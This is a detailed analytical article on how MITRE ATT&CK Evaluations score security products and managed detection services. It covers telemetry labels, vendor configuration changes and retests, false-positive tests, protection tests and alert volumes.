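
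### Whether telemetry counts as a detection

Vendors have argued about telemetry since the first round. CrowdStrike's *MITRE ATT&CK* called it "necessary but not sufficient" because a person still has to examine it to discover that anything is wrong. Jiang similarly wrote that MITRE's visibility figure can mislead buyers because it includes telemetry, which helps investigators after a break-in but is much less useful during one.

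The research firm Forrester defended telemetry in *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, using the example of an attacker looking through files and folders. Employees do this all day, so a company might prefer its product to record the activity without raising an alert. The account listing is similar, because analysts would soon learn to ignore an alert that appeared every time an administrator ran the command.

Both sides have a point, because they have different buyers in mind. A company that relies on alerts has little use for records that don't raise one, but a company whose analysts regularly search for hidden intruders depends on them. The labels used until 2023 served both kinds of buyer, provided they looked at telemetry and analytic detections separately. MITRE has since abolished the Telemetry category, so buyers whose analysts search for intruders can no longer tell from the published labels whether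 a product recorded an action without raising an alert or missed it altogether.

### Whether more context is always better

The order of the categories suggests that Technique is the best result. In *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, Chelmo (2026) advises buyers to look for Technique detections because they give analysts more context than a generic alert. Chelmo is a marketing director at Exabeam, whose software uses data from EDR products.

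Forrester was more sceptical of products that reached the Technique level for almost everything. Many techniques have legitimate uses, so a product that flags them all may overwhelm its customers with alerts. The 2025 results give some support to this worry. Sophos got the Technique label for 86 of 90 sub-steps in the run after configuration changes, and Forrester found that its product was among those that generated hundreds of alerts. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated only a handful for each scenario, because their products grouped related activity together. Forrester added that when products generated hundreds of alerts, many of those alerts had medium or low priority and might not all appear on an analyst's screen.

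The label may also be unreliable. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, examined the detection rules of three commercial products, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Vendors attach ATT&CK techniques to these rules by hand. The researchers looked at 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two of the products had rules for. In some cases the rules covered overlapping behaviour but named different techniques, and the researchers judged these choices inconsistent but equally valid. As an example of how this can happen, the security testing company NetSPI describes a single command that changes a Windows setting and belongs to two techniques and three tactics.

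MITRE's evaluators compare a product's description with the technique they intended for the sub-step. If the vendor chose a different but reasonable technique, the product can lose the top label even though its alert would have been just as useful. MITRE accepts equivalent wording, so a vendor can use its own name for the same technique, but this doesn't help a vendor that classified the action differently.

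Virkud and colleagues also found that the three products had rules for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques, but only for about a quarter when counting just the rules rated above medium risk. So a product can detect a technique through a rule whose alerts an analyst would rarely look at. More context is clearly valuable when an action is almost certainly malicious, such as stealing passwords from memory. For everyday commands, a buyer would also need to know how often the product flags them when there is no attack.

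### Whether every sub-step deserves equal weight

MITRE's summary figures count each sub-step equally. Palo Alto Networks' *Exploring Detection Tests in MITRE Round 4* (2022) argued that buyers should look beyond the high visibility figures many vendors advertised and consider the quality of the detections and the importance of what a product missed.

Graphs of the 2022 attack by Shen and colleagues show that two actions can each count as one sub-step but differ in how much they matter for tracing an intrusion. In one, a standard Windows program loaded a malicious file that the attacker had downloaded, and the rest of the intrusion on that machine followed from this. A product that missed this action could not connect the later activity to the original break-in. Earlier, Microsoft Word had loaded another file, but no later activity depended on it, so missing that action would not have affected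 the chain.

The totals also depend on how finely MITRE divides an attack. In 2025 the Scattered Spider scenario had seven steps and 62 sub-steps, while the Mustang Panda scenario had nine steps and 28 sub-steps. A combined total therefore gives the Scattered Spider scenario more than twice the weight of the other, even for a company that faces a greater threat from Mustang Panda.

But better weights are hard to choose because an action's importance varies between networks. Elastic's *Putting the MITRE ATT&CK evaluation into context*, written by a participant in the first round, noted that there is no universal "right way" to deal with much of ATT&CK. MITRE responds by publishing the result for each sub-step and letting readers decide. Shen and colleagues' ratios do not solve the problem either, because they also weight sub-steps equally. Their test of connected chains is more promising because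 it shows which omissions matter for an investigation without requiring anyone to assign points.

### Whether a human analyst's late finding should count

In 2019 MITRE had a separate category for findings by a vendor's managed security service, such as an email from an analyst explaining that somebody had stolen data. MITRE automatically marked these findings as delayed.

Jiang thought the controversy that followed was justified. The analysts knew that an attack was coming and who the attacker was, so they could have guessed things that they would not have learned from the product's data alone. This argument is sound, although Jiang's employer sells automated detection and had an interest in it. Trend Micro raised a further problem. Buyers without such a service might want to exclude the analysts' findings, but subtracting them lowered a product's detection total too much.

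MITRE dropped the category in 2020, along with other findings that depended on a lot of manual work, but the product rounds still involved people to some extent. According to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, the Delayed modifier in the 2024 round meant that the product had generated an event by itself, but a person had to add something before it met MITRE's criteria.

The company argued that buyers should treat detections with a modifier as information only, because real defenders can't repeat an attack they have missed. This argument is persuasive for configuration changes but less so for human additions, since adding context to a product's findings is a normal part of an analyst's job. How useful such a finding is depends on the delay and on the attacker. A few hours may not matter against a spy who stays for months, but could be too long against a gang that is about to encrypt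 every file. If the modifier doesn't record the length of the delay, buyers can't judge how useful the finding would have been.

### Whether rounds can be compared

MITRE changes the adversary each round, which already makes it hard to tell whether a product has improved. Chelmo complained that MITRE also presents the results differently from year to year, which confuses even experienced readers and makes it easier for vendors to pick favourable figures.

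Shen and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024. They acknowledged the early changes, but saw that MITRE had kept its framework consistent over the latest three rounds and expected their measures to last. MITRE then abolished the Telemetry category. The labels no longer show which sub-steps were visible, and three of the four measures divide by the number of visible sub-steps. If only sub-steps with alerts were counted as visible, every product's analytic coverage would be 100%.

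The labels that remain have also changed meaning. A Technique detection could be a well-described record in 2022, but had to be an alert in 2025, so a product could have improved and still have a lower percentage in 2025.

MITRE lists consistency among its principles for the 2026 round. Stable detection categories would make rounds easier to compare, but they would not be enough, because the puzzling result for archiving came from two rounds that used the same categories.

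## How vendors configure their products before and during the test

The vendor's own staff install and tune the product that MITRE tests, so every detection label partly reflects their choices. Before the attack, they choose which modules to enter and how sensitive to make them. If the product then misses something, MITRE lets them alter it and try again.

### Settings before the attack

In the 2019 round, vendors had to enter their products with default settings, according to Kaspersky's *ATT&CK Evaluation Insights*. They had to report any changes they made before the test, and MITRE published those changes on its website so that customers could copy them.

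Detection tests banned blocking, so vendors had to change their products' default configuration. Some built a special mode that only reported threats, and others turned off every component that could have blocked something. Few customers would run a product in either configuration. Turning off a component may also have reduced the number of detections, if that component would have raised alerts.

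The published descriptions vary widely in detail. MITRE's *Bitdefender Configuration*, from the 2019 round, lists the many modules in the company's package, including a "tunable" machine-learning component. The settings take up only two lines, which state that all the prevention engines were on but only reporting, and that EDR was enabled. Readers can't tell from this how Bitdefender had tuned the machine-learning component.

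MITRE's *HanSight Configuration*, from the same round, gives much more detail. HanSight entered a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many sources and searches them for signs of attack. Some of its data came from Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records Windows events according to a configuration file. The page gives the Sysmon version, lists the kinds of event Sysmon recorded, attaches the configuration file, and mentions more than 1,000 entries for including or excluding particular events.

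A customer could come close to copying that setup. But "default settings" means little for such a product, because someone has to write those entries, and HanSight knew before the test that the attack would imitate APT29.

### From the attack to the retest

In 2019 MITRE spent three days on each product, and a vendor could get permission to tune its product on the third day. By 2023 the test took four days. Cynet's *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* describes one day for each of the two attack scenarios, a third for configuration changes and retests of whatever the product had missed, and a fourth for the protection tests.

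In 2024, MITRE again ran the detection tests first, then allowed a day for changes and retests, and ran the protection tests last, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. On the day for changes, which Palo Alto Networks described as an optional fourth day, vendors could add detection rules, collect more data or alter the product's interface.

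### How MITRE marks a change

Since 2018, MITRE has marked detections that depend on such changes with a Configuration Change modifier. Under that year's rules, which NSFOCUS reprinted, MITRE compared the product with the initial configuration the vendor had described. It wanted notes on why the vendor had made the change, how it had done so and how a customer could request it. Testing a change did not always require a second attack, because the vendor could also write a rule and apply it to data from the first one.

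In 2019 MITRE began to separate changes in what a product could detect from changes in what it displayed. The 2020 rules, which MITRE kept for 2022, distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind | What the vendor alters | MITRE's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data Sources | What the sensor collects | Setting the sensor to monitor file activity |
| Detection Logic | How the product processes its data | Adding a rule, enabling an existing one or changing the sensitivity |
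| UX (user experience) | What the product displays | Showing records of new accounts that the product had collected but hidden |

If the vendor changed only the display, the product had already collected evidence of the action. If the vendor had to collect new data, the original setup had missed the action, and customers who want the same result may have to store and process more data.

Detection Logic is the hardest to interpret because it covers both existing rules, which customers may have and be able to switch on themselves, and new rules, which did not exist until the vendor had seen the attack.

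MITRE kept configuration changes when it overhauled the detection categories in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Palo Alto Networks explained the configuration change modifier much as MITRE had in 2019. The 2025 round included a run after configuration changes, and Chelmo advised readers of that year's results to check for changes made during the test.

These changes are easy to overlook, however. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* warned that MITRE's website by default showed the results after configuration changes. Readers had to clear a checkbox to see how a product did before those changes.

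### A rule written overnight

Suppose that, under the 2025 rules, the attacker runs a tool that reads the file where Chrome stores saved passwords. The product's sensor records that an unfamiliar program opened the file, but the product raises no alert, so MITRE labels the sub-step None. That night the vendor's engineers find the record and write a rule that raises an alert whenever a program other than Chrome opens the file. The next day MITRE repeats the action, and the product raises an alert about stolen browser passwords. The sub-step now counts as a Technique detection with a Configuration Change modifier.

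The vendor changed only a rule, so the sensor must already have been collecting the necessary data. The first run shows that the product's default rules did not treat the action as suspicious. The engineers also showed that they could write a working rule from that data within a day, although they knew exactly what they were looking for.

None of this shows that a customer's installation would have caught the theft. No customer had the rule on the day of the attack, and the vendor might never release it. Backup software may legitimately read the same file, so the rule could cause false alarms on an ordinary network. The retest also used the same procedure as the first run, and an attacker who got the passwords out of Chrome another way might not trigger the rule.

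A buyer who wants to know how the product would have performed that week should therefore look at the result before the change. The result after the change is more useful to existing customers, who can ask the vendor for the rule. (In a test that compares AI intruders, the testers would have to fix the defence beforehand, since a rule written after one model's attack would make the next model's task harder.)

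### How much the results depended on changes

Jiang found that 24 of the 29 vendors in the 2020 round made configuration changes. The number per vendor ranged from 4 to 88 and averaged 28. These figures probably count detections that carried the modifier, and a single new rule could have produced several such detections. An average of 28 across 24 vendors gives 672, about 9% of the round's 7,350 detections, which matches the share Jiang attributes to changes.

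About 68% of the detections that followed a change were labeled Technique, and 18% were telemetry. Jiang concluded that vendors had done their best to get their detections into the highest categories.

Configuration changes can raise a vendor's total substantially. In 2023, according to Cynet, one vendor's analytic coverage rose from 78% to 98% after changes, or about 28 more of the 143 sub-steps. Another vendor's analytic coverage rose from 96% to 100%, and a third's visibility from 85% to 100%. Cynet competes with these vendors and complained that they advertised only the higher figures.

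Shen and colleagues' quality scores measure the share of visible sub-steps that had no modifier for a change or a delay. In 2020, SentinelOne, ReaQta and CyCraft had nearly perfect scores. OpenText and Deep Instinct scored around 60%, so about two in five of their visible sub-steps had a modifier.

Scores also varied by technique. The lowest score in 2020 was 54.2%, for stealing stored passwords, which in that attack were read from Chrome with a malicious tool. Shen and colleagues suggested that products had trouble with techniques closely tied to the local environment, for which vendors had to adjust their detection policies. Quality scores have risen over the years, but in 2022 only four products could detect such techniques without extra effort.

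The researchers interpreted a high score as a sign that a product works in different environments with little human intervention. A high score is weak evidence of this, because each vendor had set up its product for one test network. A low score is also ambiguous, because it may reflect delayed detections instead of configuration changes.

The quality score can fall when a vendor improves its results. A product that records 90 of 100 sub-steps, all promptly and without configuration changes, has a quality score of 1.00. If the vendor then uses the retest to pick up eight more, visibility rises from 0.90 to 0.98, but quality falls to 90 ÷ 98, or 0.92. Buyers should therefore read quality alongside visibility measured before the changes.

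### The dispute over settings and retests

Forrester warned in 2024 that vendors claiming 100% might have switched on settings that would be unrealistic in a real network. Chelmo calls a product tuned this way "MITRE Mode" and says many vendors are accused of using configurations that need too much computing power for everyday use.

Chelmo also says that in 2023 many vendors added a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool to their threat intelligence. A product could then recognise the tool itself, which would be little evidence that it could catch the real Turla group. This would be a serious abuse, but he doesn't name the vendors or give evidence.

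The complaint about sensitivity has better support. Forrester reported that in earlier rounds some products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, far more than analysts could reasonably handle. Vendors risked little by using very sensitive settings in those rounds. Kaspersky pointed out that the machines in the 2019 test had no ordinary user activity that could set off false alarms. MITRE has tested for false positives since 2024, which makes such settings riskier.

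Cynet has criticized retests, comparing them to a time machine that lets a security team go back to the moment it missed a threat. It alleged that some vendors asked for second, third or even fourth retries in 2024. But it conceded that a vendor's staff might have made a mistake in setting up the product, which a retest allows them to correct. Without a retest, a forgotten setting could look like a basic weakness in the product.

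A broader defence of letting vendors change their configuration and retest is that the programme aims to improve products. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the evaluation as feedback for vendors, and a vendor can use a retest to check whether its fix works.

Customers can also benefit from vendors' configuration changes. Wolf & Company's *Using the ATT&CK Evaluations to Fill Defensive Gaps* used the results of a 2022 managed-services evaluation to show that readers could look up a vendor's changes and make them themselves.

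This defence is convincing for retests, because MITRE marks the changes and publishes the results without them, but much less so for the initial settings. MITRE applies a modifier to a rule the vendor wrote overnight during the test, but not to the same rule written a week before it. A vendor could therefore spend months tuning its product for the announced adversary and still truthfully advertise "no configuration changes". Forrester's *Winning MITRE ATT&CK, Losing Sight Of Customers*, about the 2020 round, objected that customers would not have this time to prepare. Readers have to rely on the configuration pages for the initial settings, and these pages can be as short as Bitdefender's.

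Chelmo suggests measuring how much each product slows down computers, which would reveal resource-heavy settings without banning them. He also proposes testing an ordinary copy bought from a reseller, as researchers at the University of Piraeus have done. Vendors could still prepare by adding rules to the product they sell, but their customers would then have those rules too. If MITRE's staff also had to set up every product, however, their mistakes could affect the results.

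### What the vendors entered in 2025

Vendors also choose which of their products to enter. Jiang noted an unusual case from 2020, in which Elastic left out its own EDR product and combined its platform with Sysmon and Winlogbeat, a free tool that forwards Windows logs. Elastic's scores therefore did not measure the EDR product a customer might have been considering, and only readers who opened the configuration page would have known.

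In most earlier rounds, vendors typically entered their EDR tool. The 2025 entries were much more varied, as Forrester pointed out:

- Trend Micro used modules for endpoint, network and cloud security, as well as exposure management, which looks for weaknesses before an attacker can exploit them.
- WithSecure combined endpoint protection and exposure management with extended detection and response (XDR), which brings together data from endpoints and other sources.
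- Cyberani, whose entry was part of a managed service, used a SIEM system, XDR, a threat intelligence platform and a sandbox for analysing suspicious files.

The Scattered Spider scenario shows why the extra modules matter. The attacker used AWS to run commands on the company's computers. Sophos explained that AWS's log recorded that someone had sent a command but hid its contents by default, while the endpoint sensor recorded the command itself. A vendor with only one of these sources would have seen only part of what happened.

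The attacker later created a new server in the company's AWS account. An automated AWS template installed Sophos's sensor on it, so Sophos could watch what the attacker did next. A customer with the same product but without that kind of automation would have had no sensor on that server.

The range of entries made the 2025 test more realistic, since large companies combine several kinds of security software, but it also made the totals harder to compare. If Trend Micro detects an action that a competitor misses, its endpoint sensor may be better, or the detection may have come from a network module that the competitor did not enter. A company that buys only the endpoint product would not get the detections that depend on other modules.

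MITRE's results for some earlier rounds list the type of data behind each detection. Shen and colleagues counted 9 types in 2019 and 41 in 2022, although MITRE had also changed how it classified them. A buyer can use these lists to exclude detections that rely on a module it doesn't plan to buy, but it has to check each sub-step individually.

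## Testing blocking, background noise and false alarms

Before 2024, MITRE scored products only on how they handled the attacker's actions, so very sensitive settings did little harm to a vendor's results. On a customer's network, harmless actions vastly outnumber malicious ones, and the same settings would produce more false alarms than analysts could handle. MITRE began testing blocking in 2020 and false alarms in 2024, and both additions led to arguments with vendors about how a good product should behave.

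### Why counting detections rewards noisy products

Suppose an attacker carries out 50 actions on a company's network on a day when employees and ordinary software carry out 100,000. A product flags 90% of the malicious actions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 45 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only 31% of its alerts are correct. Most of the alerts are false despite the low error rate because there are 2,000 times as many harmless actions as malicious ones.

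The vendor could also choose a more cautious or a more sensitive setting:

| Setting | Malicious actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 (0.005%) | 89% |
| Medium | 45 of 50 (90%) | 100 (0.1%) | 31% |
| Sensitive | 49 of 50 (98%) | 1,000 (1%) | 5% |

A test of only the 50 malicious actions would rank the sensitive setting first and the cautious one last. Most analysts would prefer the reverse order, because the sensitive setting would give them about 20 false alarms to investigate for every real one.

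These numbers are invented, but real ones can be just as lopsided. According to Microsoft, programs on a Mac open the files of Keychain, where macOS stores passwords, well over 400 times an hour on average. Password thieves open the same files. A product that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless accesses would raise about ten false alerts per Mac per day.

### How MITRE tests blocking

Mistakes do more harm when a product also blocks what it flags. A false alert wastes an analyst's time, but a false block can stop an employee's work or, as Palo Alto Networks pointed out, disrupt a process the business depends on.

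MITRE introduced protection tests in the Carbanak and FIN7 round of 2020. The vendor turns blocking on, and MITRE runs a short attack. MITRE records Blocked if the product stopped the attack and None if it did not, and the results show which step the attacker had reached. After the 2020 round, Microsoft (2021) advertised that its product had blocked everything on Linux. Vendors can skip these tests. In 2022, 22 of the 30 participants took part, and ESET's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Enterprise 2025* puts the usual share since 2024 at two-thirds.

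Shen and colleagues compiled the results of the nine tests in the 2022 round:

| Test | Products that blocked the attack | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
| 2 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 16 of 22 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 12 of 22 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 15 of 22 | 68.2% |
| 6 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 7 (Linux) | 9 of 17 | 52.9% |
| 8 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 9 | 18 of 22 | 81.8% |

The Linux test had fewer participants because five of the 22 products did not support Linux. Of the 17 that did, barely half blocked the attack.

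In the detection test, the actions in Tests 3 to 6 had formed one connected attack on a single computer. MITRE split that attack into four separate protection tests, and three of them had low block rates. Test 4 had only two steps, in which the attacker dumped data from the C drive and from the registry, the database of Windows settings. Shen and colleagues argued that the pieces were too short, because products need data from several connected steps to identify an attack with enough confidence to block it.

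This is plausible, but the results don't prove it. Test 6 was also a piece of the same attack, and 20 of 22 products blocked it. The researchers noted that tests 3, 4 and 5 used stealthier methods than the other tests, and that some of these methods looked like an administrator's work. MITRE did not run the whole attack as a protection test, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from splitting it up rather than from the stealthier methods.

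The block rate also doesn't show how far the attacker got before being blocked. Tests 1 and 2 both had a block rate of 95.5%, but the attacker generally got further in test 2. In test 1, an employee opened an emailed Word document that downloaded and ran a program based on Emotet, a well-known piece of malware. Most products stopped the attack as soon as the document opened. In test 2, the attacker logged in remotely with a stolen password, which looked normal, and then downloaded a program based on TrickBot, also well-known malware. Only half of the products blocked the attack around the time this program started and contacted the attacker's server. Most of the others blocked it only when the program was collecting information about the system.

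However, an earlier block isn't always better. Shen and colleagues treated a block that came before the attacker's intent was clear as a sign of an aggressive product, which might also block legitimate work. The 2022 round included no harmless activity, so it couldn't test this.

### What an early block hides

Suppose two products both stop an infected document from opening, which ends the attack. They get the same result, even if only one of them would have caught the password theft three steps later. If an attacker later uses a document that neither product recognises, the other product's customers could have their passwords stolen without being alerted.

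CrowdStrike encountered this problem in a round with nine protection tests. The company wrote in *Falcon Platform Identity Protection Shuts Down MITRE ATT&CK Adversaries* that it had to disable its identity protection, which guards against misuse of stolen logins, before the evaluation could start, and that it then blocked the attack in all nine tests. The results are informative about the rest of the product, but a customer with identity protection might never have needed those other defenses.

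Detection tests have the opposite problem, because they let an attack continue long after many products would have stopped it. ESET said its software would have blocked the Cl0p and LockBit ransomware in the first run of the 2024 detection tests. A product may therefore fail to detect some actions late in a scripted attack that real attackers might never have reached against its customers.

Protection tests cover the later steps of an attack because MITRE starts each part separately, but the product then has to classify those steps without data on the activity that led to them.

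### Short attacks and the vendors' objections

Before 2024, MITRE's protection tests reused parts of each round's main attack. The 2023 round had 13 of these tests, and ESET blocked 10. For 2024, MITRE wrote a separate plan made up of "micro emulations", which are short series of techniques that attackers often use together. The attacker starts inside the network. MITRE's *Ransomware Protections Micros* (2024) lists three kinds of behaviour: finding and stealing files, finding and encrypting files, and spreading to other machines. MITRE said the format allows a precise, controlled test of how products respond once an attacker has got past the first defences.

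Vendors disliked the ten tests. ESET complained that they focused on isolated steps, some of which were not clearly malicious, and that blocking those steps could harm customers. Microsoft said that MITRE had designed the tests to evade protection, so that they no longer resembled a real attack. In some of them, a user with high privileges ran programs signed with a trusted certificate, activity that Microsoft sees on thousands of Windows machines a day. The product received no sign that anyone had stolen the account or the certificate. Microsoft announced that it would not implement the test's recommendations because they would cause outages for its customers.

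Forrester, which had no product in the test, partly agreed. It thought expecting a product to block every micro emulation was unrealistic. In the first test, for example, the attacker archived files and sent them out with rclone, a legitimate file-copying program, as companies do for backups. But Forrester valued the short tests for showing how well a product blocks each part of an attack.

Microsoft is right that a product can't block every signed program that an administrator runs. But attackers do steal administrators' accounts, and a product may miss the start of an intrusion, for instance because it began on a computer without a sensor. The micro emulations fairly test that situation, though their results are hard to interpret, because a result of "None" can mean either that the product failed to recognise an attack or that its vendor deliberately leaves such actions alone.

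### Background noise and alert volume in 2024

In its call for participants for the 2024 round, MITRE Engenuity also announced that it would add background noise and report false positives. MITRE's staff now mixed harmless actions, such as ordinary file sharing, into the attack. Some of these actions served as checks for false positives, and Palo Alto Networks counted 20 such checks in the detection tests and 30 in the protection tests. According to *The Numbers Game* (Zugec, 2024), a review of the results written for the vendor Bitdefender, a product that reported one of them got a false positive. MITRE also began to publish how many alerts each product raised and how severe the product had rated them.

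Vendors accepted these changes more readily than the micro emulations. ESET described the checks as a way to stop vendors from gaming the test by detecting everything, and Palo Alto Networks and Bitdefender welcomed them too. Microsoft reported no false positives. Bitdefender had six in the detection tests, where it also flagged 91% of the attack. According to Cybereason's *RSAC 2025*, some products had almost as many false positives as real detections, while Cybereason's own had none.

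Forrester found that one product raised more than a million alerts over three scenarios. The number of alerts of high or critical severity ranged from fewer than 10 for some products to more than 5,000 for others.

Such extremes distort the averages that vendors quote. ThreatDown's *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation results* contrasts the company's 504 alerts with an average of over 60,520 for the 19 participants. But a single product with a million alerts adds more than 50,000 to an average across 19 products. Zugec gave an average of 35,000 alerts for Bitdefender's competitors and a median of 209. The two companies evidently counted alerts differently, but ThreatDown's 504 does not look low compared with that median.

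Forrester also estimated the cost of storing the alerts in a central log system. It assumed that LockBit hits 10,000 computers, each alert takes up a kilobyte and storage costs $0.30 per gigabyte. Storing one attack's alerts then costs between $0.006 and $471, depending on the product. These figures imply that the quietest product raised two alerts per computer and the noisiest about 157,000. Even $471 is trivial for a company with 10,000 computers. The calculation leaves out the time analysts would spend on the alerts, which costs far more.

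### The 2025 tests

For 2025, MITRE put more emphasis on protection. Forrester listed seven tests:

- credential theft
- identity providers
- movement from unmanaged to managed devices
- malware that gives the attacker a first foothold
- malware that then spreads to other machines
- false positives
- an attack on the company's AWS account

According to Forrester, the aim was now also to see whether a product stopped the attack before the attacker could steal passwords or gain lasting access.

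The sixth test contained no attack. MITRE's *Protections Test 6 Scenario (NOISE ONLY)* describes nine harmless actions by one employee at one workstation, most about a minute apart. The employee schedules a daily backup script, writes a note, searches the web for ways to speed up Windows, and lists the running programs and the network settings. The employee then logs in to a server remotely, downloads and installs a task manager called TaskCoach, and checks the computer's language settings.

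MITRE gave seven of the nine actions the ATT&CK labels they would have had in an attack. The employee downloads TaskCoach with curl, which MITRE's Mustang Panda attacker used to upload stolen files, and displays the network settings with the same command as that attacker. A product that flags anything matching an ATT&CK technique would therefore fail.

Forrester reported that three products, from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked something during this test. CrowdStrike (2025), which claimed a perfect result, described the outcomes as "Reported" and "Not reported", so some of the three may only have raised an alert, which would be a much smaller mistake than stopping an employee's work.

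Cybereason nevertheless advertised "zero false positives" for the round. Elsewhere on the same page it claimed only "minimal" false positives, which fits Forrester's account better. Sophos published a long analysis of the round but didn't discuss its result in this test.

### The test that MITRE dropped

MITRE discarded the second test for every vendor. In that test, the attacker manipulated the trust relationships between the company's identity provider, which logs employees in, and its other systems. An administrator sets up these relationships so that the other systems accept the identity provider's confirmation of who an employee is. An intruder who can manipulate them may be able to log in as any employee.

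Administrators also change trust relationships, for example when their company adopts a new cloud service. According to Forrester, MITRE dropped the test because such legitimate changes were difficult to distinguish from malicious ones.

MITRE knew the truth in one sense, because its own staff had carried out the attack. Testers call this knowledge the ground truth and score each product against it. But a product can use only the recorded events. If an attacker and an administrator would make the same change and leave the same record, a product can pass the test by blocking every such change, including legitimate ones. A product that allows the change may be behaving exactly as its customers want. Scoring either result would have rewarded a vendor's policy rather than its ability to recognise attacks.

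The surrounding events can sometimes settle the matter. In the Scattered Spider scenario, Sophos noticed that legitimate administrators ran several of the same commands as the attacker. It considered the attacker's commands worth investigating because they came from a user who had logged in remotely from outside the company, and because people rarely ran them on that computer. MITRE could have built a similar difference into the identity test by running a legitimate change and a malicious one with different histories, and crediting only products that told them apart. (A test of AI intruders needs the same kind of difference if the network also has simulated employees.)

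Dropping the test was better than publishing misleading results. But as a result, the 2025 protection evaluation doesn't cover a serious kind of attack, which is dangerous partly because it looks like normal administration.

### How much the false-alarm tests can show

The tests include very few harmless actions. If a product raised no false alerts on 30 of them, its true false-alert rate could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the 30 were a random sample of everyday activity. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, MITRE would need about 3,000 harmless actions with no false alerts.

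The sample isn't random either. MITRE chose many of the actions because they resemble attacks, so a clean result is more impressive than it would be on a random sample. For the same reason, a poor result can't be read as an everyday error rate. Bitdefender's six false positives are 30% of the 20 checks in the detection tests, but that doesn't mean its product flags 30% of what employees do. The checks can expose products that react to any suspicious-looking command, but they can't replace a trial on the buyer's own network.

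Other testers use small samples too. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026) put Bitdefender's product through a 14-step attack and five scenarios of harmless administration. The product handled four of the five harmless scenarios correctly.

A test network also has no real employees with regular habits. Many products learn over time what is normal for each person and computer, and treat departures from it as suspicious. Forrester pointed out that MITRE's tests don't allow for this kind of tuning. A product could raise fewer false alarms in a test because the network is quiet, or more because it has no months of history showing that a harmless command is routine.

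Alert counts are hard to compare because products group alerts differently. In 2025 Cybereason reported the whole attack in six cases, each combining many related events, while Trend Micro and Sophos each raised hundreds of alerts. CrowdStrike describes MITRE's figure as the number of alerts an analyst would have to assess. By that standard, a case with 50 events counts once, even if the analyst has to open and read all 50.

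Grouping alerts can save a lot of work, and Forrester wants every vendor to move towards it. A product can group alerts without missing anything, and some vendors with very few alerts in 2024 still showed the whole attack. Others miss more, such as ESET, whose detection score of 66.67% in 2025 was well below Sophos's. ESET defended its score by arguing that many sub-steps matter little to an analyst who has already seen the serious ones. This is reasonable if the remaining alerts are enough to uncover the intrusion and trace it through the network, but neither a low alert count nor a high detection score can show whether they are. To find out, MITRE would have to watch analysts investigate the attack using only what the product showed them.

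## Evaluations of managed services staffed by human analysts

Many companies pay for managed detection and response (MDR) instead of investigating their own alerts. The provider's analysts watch the customer's network, decide which alerts matter and advise on what to do. In a 2021 survey by MITRE Engenuity and Cybersecurity Insiders, 68% of respondents used outside security services, but 47% had no confidence in the technology or the people, according to MITRE (2022). MITRE has completed two rounds of tests of these services, in which its staff play both the attacker and the customer and judge what the analysts tell them.

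### The rules in 2022 and 2024

MITRE Engenuity (2021) called for participants in October 2021. *MITRE Expands Security Testing to Services, Deception Tools & More* (Iwuozor, 2021) reported that providers would not learn the adversary's identity until the test ended, and that they could not block the attack or clean up after it. Afterwards, MITRE would go through the attack with each provider and explain how it had matched the provider's analysis to MITRE's actions.

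Providers' accounts confirm these rules for both rounds. In 2022 MITRE also withheld the list of possible techniques that vendors receive in product rounds, according to Critical Start's *2022 MITRE ENGENUITY™ ATT&CK® Evaluations for Managed Services* (2022). Sophos describes the same secrecy for 2024 and says that providers had to turn off their protection features.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
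| Adversary | OilRig, an Iranian espionage group | menuPass, a Chinese espionage group, and an affiliate of the ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware operation |
| Providers in the results | 15 | 11 |
| Adversary and techniques disclosed beforehand | No | No |
| Blocking | Off | Off |
| Response to the attack | Not allowed | Not assessed |
| Actions counted | 74 techniques in 10 steps | 43 of 172 sub-steps in 15 steps |
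| Time to detect measured | No | Yes |

Trend Micro also completed the 2022 test. Its team came across sensitive information by accident and told MITRE, which did not publish the company's results.

### Reported and detected actions

MITRE ran the OilRig attack in July 2022 on a network of six computers. An employee opened a malicious Word document, which installed a program that gave the attacker remote control. Over the next two days, the attacker stole passwords and planted a web shell (a file for running commands through a web server) on the company's email server. From there the attacker reached a database server and emailed out a backup of the database.

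The 15 providers reported between 39 (Atos) and 73 (CrowdStrike) of the 74 techniques, according to the figures in *MSSPs Fare Well in First MITRE Evaluations* (Shread, 2022). Eleven of them reported between 76% and 85% of the techniques. The web shell failed in two providers' tests, so MITRE could not run four or five of the techniques against them.

To get credit for a technique, a provider had to report the action to MITRE with enough context to explain it; raw telemetry alone did not count. MITRE warned that providers had often detected techniques they didn't report, either because they thought the customer didn't need to know or because other information already implied them.

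In *Crude OilRig*, the provider Red Canary's account of the test, Donohue lists 16 commands that the attacker's program ran on the first employee's computer within five minutes. They showed, among other things, the current user, the members of several administrator groups and the computer's open network connections.

Suppose a provider's tool records all 16. The analyst tells the customer that unknown malware is exploring the network, lists the commands that looked up administrators, and correctly recommends isolating the computer. The analyst leaves out netstat, the command that shows open connections, because it would not change the advice. Netstat then counts as not reported in the managed-services round, even though the tool recorded it. That record would have counted as telemetry in that year's product round.

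Other omissions would matter more, though a simple count gives them the same weight. The last of the 16 commands looked up the address of the email server, and about three and a half hours later the attacker copied the web shell to that server. An analyst who left out that command would have withheld a clue to the attacker's next target.

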